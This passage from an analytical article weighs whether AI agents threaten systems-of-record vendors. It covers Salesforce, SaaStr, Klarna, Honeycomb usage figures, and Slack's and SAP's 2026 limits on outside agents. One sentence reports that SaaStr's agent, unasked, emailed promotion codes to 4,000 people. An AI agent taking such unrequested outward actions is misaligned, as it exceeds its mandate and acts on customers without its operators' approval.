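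The best evidence for the critics comes from SaaStr, a small company that runs conferences for software businesses and is an enthusiastic customer. It had agents working through Salesforce's API for months before Headless 360 launched, and says the Salesforce connection for its main agent took about 20 minutes to build. The critics are therefore right that agents could already access Salesforce. Headless 360 adds descriptions an agent can read for itself, which matters more to a company without programmers.

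Salesforce hasn't fully committed to MCP or to software without screens. Jayesh Govindarjan, an executive who helped design Headless 360, told VentureBeat that he was "not at all sure" MCP would remain the standard, which is one reason Salesforce also offers APIs and a command-line interface. The product page says that Salesforce's browser screens "are not going away".

### From seats to metered use

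The August announcement gave no prices. VentureBeat reported in April that Salesforce was moving Agentforce from charging per seat to charging for use. By late August its chief executive, Marc Benioff, was describing a mix, with some customers wanting to pay per user or per agent and others by use or by result, according to Millward (2026), in *Salesforce CEO Benioff Says 'Apps Are Not Dying'*.

Suppose a vendor charges $100 a month per seat, and a customer cuts 50 seats to five because agents now do most of the work. The vendor loses $4,500 a month. If it charges 10 cents for each agent action, it needs 45,000 actions a month to make up the loss. Per-action pricing also makes the customer's bill harder to predict, because the customer now pays for an agent's failed attempts and repeated searches, which cost nothing extra when a clerk with a paid seat made them.

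### What the usage figures count

The most useful figures on agents' share of work come from Honeycomb, a monitoring product. Agents make nearly 20% of its interactive queries, and Honeycomb's *What Comes After Observability?* reports about 2 million agent-initiated query runs a month. The number of queries by people has not fallen. If it had stayed level, agents' one-fifth share would mean that total queries had grown by about a quarter.

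That is evidence that agents can increase use of a product without making people use its interface less. But Honeycomb doesn't say whether its customer base grew over the same period. If it did, each engineer might be making fewer queries than before.

The figures are even less informative about changes to official records. Honeycomb's *What is Model Context Protocol?* reports that the vast majority of agents' tool calls at Honeycomb only run queries and that most of the tools are read-only. Honeycomb's users are also software engineers, who took up agents early, so agents could account for a much smaller share of activity in a payables department.

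Salesforce's usage figures are more relevant but harder to interpret. Benioff said in August that calls through MCP and the command line had risen sixfold, but Millward gives no starting number. EconoTimes' *Salesforce Raises Revenue Outlook as AI Use Grows in Fiscal Q3* (2026) reports that the company counted 7.2 billion tasks by its AI agents and features in the quarter that ended on October 31, compared with a restated 4 billion in an earlier period. Because this total combines agents with other AI features, it could include drafted emails as well as changed contracts. It doesn't show how many official records agents altered, or what share of all changes they made.

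### A CRM that almost nobody opens

SaaStr is a more detailed case, though small and unusual. It has three employees and more than 20 agents, and a person looks at Salesforce's screens perhaps once a week. One agent, called 10K, reads sales data through the API, compares it with data from other systems and assigns the staff their tasks for the week. Another manages more than 100 conference sponsors, looking up each sponsor's contract and deadlines and sending reminders.

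SaaStr kept Salesforce as its system of record, as the first view predicts. It spends more than $300,000 on agents, about 15 times what it spends on Salesforce licences, which puts the licences at roughly $20,000. Some of the agent money also goes to Salesforce, which sells Agentforce and owns Qualified, both of which SaaStr uses.

But SaaStr has also moved some functions out of Salesforce. Its staff now get their sales reports, goals and daily priorities from 10K, 14,230 lines of SaaStr's own code running on another company's platform. Salesforce used to sell that kind of overview to managers. The records are still in Salesforce, as are the connections that other agents depend on.

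SaaStr gave those connections as its reason for turning down free migration offers from other CRM vendors. It estimated that a move would cost more than $200,000 and leave its agents working poorly for three or four months. On those figures, rebuilding the agents would cost about ten times as much as the licences. A customer that renews for this reason may be staying as much because leaving is expensive as because the product is good.

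SaaStr advocates for AI agents and reports its own results, so its sales figures deserve caution. While the article's author was writing, SaaStr's agent 10K, without being asked, picked out 4,000 people who had shown interest in a conference and emailed them all promotion codes. SaaStr describes this with pride, but it would worry a more cautious company.

### What Klarna replaced

Klarna, the Swedish payments company, is the most cited example of a company dropping its systems of record for AI. In August 2024 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told investors that Klarna had stopped using Salesforce and would soon stop using Workday, which sells HR and finance software. Many people concluded that a language model had replaced both products.

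Siemiatkowski corrected this in a post on X in March 2025. He said Klarna had combined data from many separate products in its own system, rather than putting its customer data into a language model. Klarna built that system partly on Neo4j, a commercial database that stores the links between records as well as the records. According to news reports, Klarna was moving its staff records to Deel, another vendor's HR product.

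Klarna's departure from Salesforce is evidence that a large customer can move its data and rules elsewhere. Klarna still needed a database, a data model and permissions, which its own engineers now have to maintain. In HR, it reportedly replaced one vendor with another, as companies did long before agents. Klarna's CEO, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, doubted that most companies would follow Klarna and thought it more likely that a few software vendors would do the same work for everyone else.

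Amble says a buyer can add agents to the existing system, build a new one, or buy a product designed for agents from the start. SaaStr added agents to its existing system, while Klarna built a new one for its customer data. Amble thinks few companies without strong engineering teams will build and maintain their own, because development and upkeep tend to use up the savings on licences. VentureBeat cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that some companies are trying to build entire CRM replacements with AI coding tools. Coding agents have improved quickly enough to make such attempts plausible, but a replacement is complete only when billing and support have run on the new system for a while and the old contract has ended.

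### Salesforce's results

If customers were leaving systems of record in large numbers, CRM vendors should see losses before ledger vendors do, because a ledger is harder to replace. Salesforce, a CRM vendor, has not reported such losses. According to Millward, its attrition was near a record low in the quarter to July 31, and its net new annual orders had their strongest growth in four years.

In the following quarter, Salesforce's revenue rose 13% to $11.63 billion, according to Wheatley (2026), in *Salesforce's stock nosedives as soft guidance undermines a stellar quarter*. Informatica, a data management company that Salesforce did not yet own a year earlier, contributed $470 million of that revenue, according to Xinhua's *Salesforce reports record Q3 revenue despite falling net income* (2026). Without Informatica, revenue would have grown by between 8% and 9%.

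However, attrition can stay low for some time after customers decide to leave. A customer that decides today to build its own CRM may keep paying until its contract runs out, and Benioff says Salesforce has been lengthening its contracts. A company can also renew but buy fewer seats. Benioff called seats "durable" in December, but a chief executive's description doesn't show how many seats customers are buying.

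It is also hard to tell how far spending has moved to metered use. EconoTimes cites earlier company figures of about $3.9 billion in combined annual recurring revenue from Agentforce and Data 360. That is about 8% of the roughly $46 billion in revenue Salesforce expects this year, and it includes Data 360, which isn't an agent product. *Salesforce Stops Reporting AI Revenue After Four Quarters* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the latest results no longer give a separate figure for Agentforce. If so, outsiders no longer have the best measure of what customers pay for agents, and the task count is a poor substitute.

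Investors have been much more pessimistic than the sales figures would suggest. By the April launch, a fund that tracks software shares had fallen about 28% from its peak the previous September, which VentureBeat attributes to fear that AI would make software obsolete. On December 2, Salesforce's shares dropped more than 10% after it forecast quarterly revenue of $12.14 billion to $12.29 billion, at most 1.6% below the $12.34 billion analysts had expected. The drop shows that investors are nervous about Salesforce's future, but it isn't evidence that customers are leaving.

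### How a vendor can limit other companies' agents

Customers may also stay because the vendor controls how an outside agent reaches their data. Amble warns that established vendors can make their APIs "painful, gated, incomplete, or economically unattractive". A vendor can forbid certain uses by contract, set rate limits that make permitted uses too slow to be practical, or charge fees that make a competitor's agent more expensive than the vendor's own. It can also leave an operation out of the API, so that an outside agent may be able to find an item in a catalogue but not order it.

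In May 2025, Slack changed its API terms to forbid bulk export of messages and the use of API data to train language models. It also limited commercial apps sold outside its marketplace to one request a minute for conversation history, with at most 15 messages per request. At that rate, copying a million messages takes about 46 days. The limit did not apply to apps that a company builds for its own use.

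These changes hurt companies such as Glean, whose products copy a customer's messages into an index and let employees search it with AI. Slack said it made the changes to protect customer data, and this reason has some merit. A copied index gives attackers another place to steal messages from, and it may keep showing messages to people who have lost access to them in Slack. The changes also favour Slack's own AI search. Agents can still search Slack through its MCP server, which became generally available in 2026, but they depend on Slack for every search.

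### SAP's policy on outside agents

SAP went further on April 27, 2026, with its *API Policy*, which bars AI systems that "plan, select, or execute sequences of API calls" from using its APIs, except through routes SAP has endorsed. The policy also prohibits large-scale data extraction outside those routes. SAP may monitor use and slow, suspend or end access for customers that break the rules. The policy is part of the product's documentation, as National Law Review explains, and limits customers to published APIs unless SAP permits otherwise.

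Suppose the clerk's finance system is SAP's and the agent runs in Claude. The clerk is entitled to pay INV-881, the token names the clerk, and the API for scheduling the payment is published. The agent still breaks the policy if it chooses and makes the calls by itself, whereas a conventional program that makes the same calls in a fixed order for a documented purpose does not.

Accounts differ on how outside agents may connect to SAP. Techzine's *SAP blocks external AI agents, Salesforce and ServiceNow don't* reports that Thomas Saueressig, an SAP executive, said in May that they could work only through Joule, SAP's own assistant, using Agent2Agent (A2A), a protocol by which one agent passes work to another. The article quotes no exceptions from him. However, an SAP presentation dated May 30 (SAP, 2026) says customers may use any company's AI platform over A2A or MCP, and describes an MCP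 gateway that SAP sells as part of its integration software. ASUG, a group of SAP customers, also lists both routes. The clerk's agent could therefore probably pay the invoice through the gateway without Joule.

So far SAP has put a technical block on only one interface, ODP-RFC, which companies use to copy data out of SAP in bulk. A security patch has blocked prohibited uses of it since June 9, but customers can postpone the patch until December 31. For everything else, SAP says it will talk to a customer before restricting access and has no automatic blocks or penalties. A finance department whose agent breaks the policy may therefore notice nothing for months, even though its payment process depends on access that SAP can withdraw.

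### Security reasons and competition objections

SAP gives two main reasons for the policy. One is load, since automated AI traffic is growing several times faster than human activity and arrives in bursts that the APIs were not built for. SAP's chief executive, Christian Klein, said it has to slow an API when "millions of calls" reach it, according to ERP Today's *SAP API Policy Raises New Questions About ERP Integration and AI Access*. The other is security, since staff may connect agents that their company has not approved, and those agents can get around its usual defences.

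The load argument justifies a limit on the number of calls better than a rule about who chooses them. A badly written overnight import can flood an API just as an agent can. SAP's presentation uses the example of bots that collect data for training and for answering questions, and their load is very different from that of an agent paying three invoices. At Honeycomb, an agent's query costs on average about half as much to serve as a person's, because agents search more narrowly. Honeycomb is a monitoring product, and a ledger may behave differently, but the comparison shows that agents don't always place a heavier load on a system than people do.

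The security argument is stronger. A gateway that identifies the agent, limits its tools and logs its calls addresses real weaknesses, and many customers have no such gateway. But the gateway does not have to be SAP's, because SAP could publish its requirements and accept any gateway that met them.

Critics see a competition problem because SAP also sells agents. Forrester's *SAP Is Attempting To Become The Gatekeeper Of Enterprise AI* (2026) argues that agents from Microsoft, Salesforce and ServiceNow would have to work through an SAP agent, over a connection that SAP governs and meters. Rivals would then depend on SAP for both speed and price. In October, Philipp Herzig, SAP's chief technology officer, described the strategy as open. According to *SAP beefs up Business AI Platform and Joule* (Tredger, 2026), he added that customers see no need to build their own agent where SAP offers one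 for its core areas. SAP has a clear commercial interest in customers believing this.

Customers have objected too. DSAG, the German-speaking SAP user group, called the restrictions unacceptable, according to *SAP API Disruption* (Färbinger, 2026). It has asked for clear contract terms, time to adapt, protection for existing integrations and published thresholds for fair use (CustomerThink, *SAP Draws a Perimeter around Agentic AI*). SAP has since said that it doesn't expect the policy to affect integrations that use published APIs for their documented purpose. That doesn't reassure companies that want an agent to make decisions, such as which invoices to import.

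The price is the largest unknown. Forrester reported in May that SAP was letting customers build agents with Joule Studio and run them for free until the end of 2026, but had not published prices for 2027. Klein has said that customers will not have to pay for access to their own data, but Techzine notes that a spoken assurance is not a contract. Forrester advises customers to get price ceilings into any renewal they sign this year. A finance department will have much less room to bargain once its agents handle every invoice.
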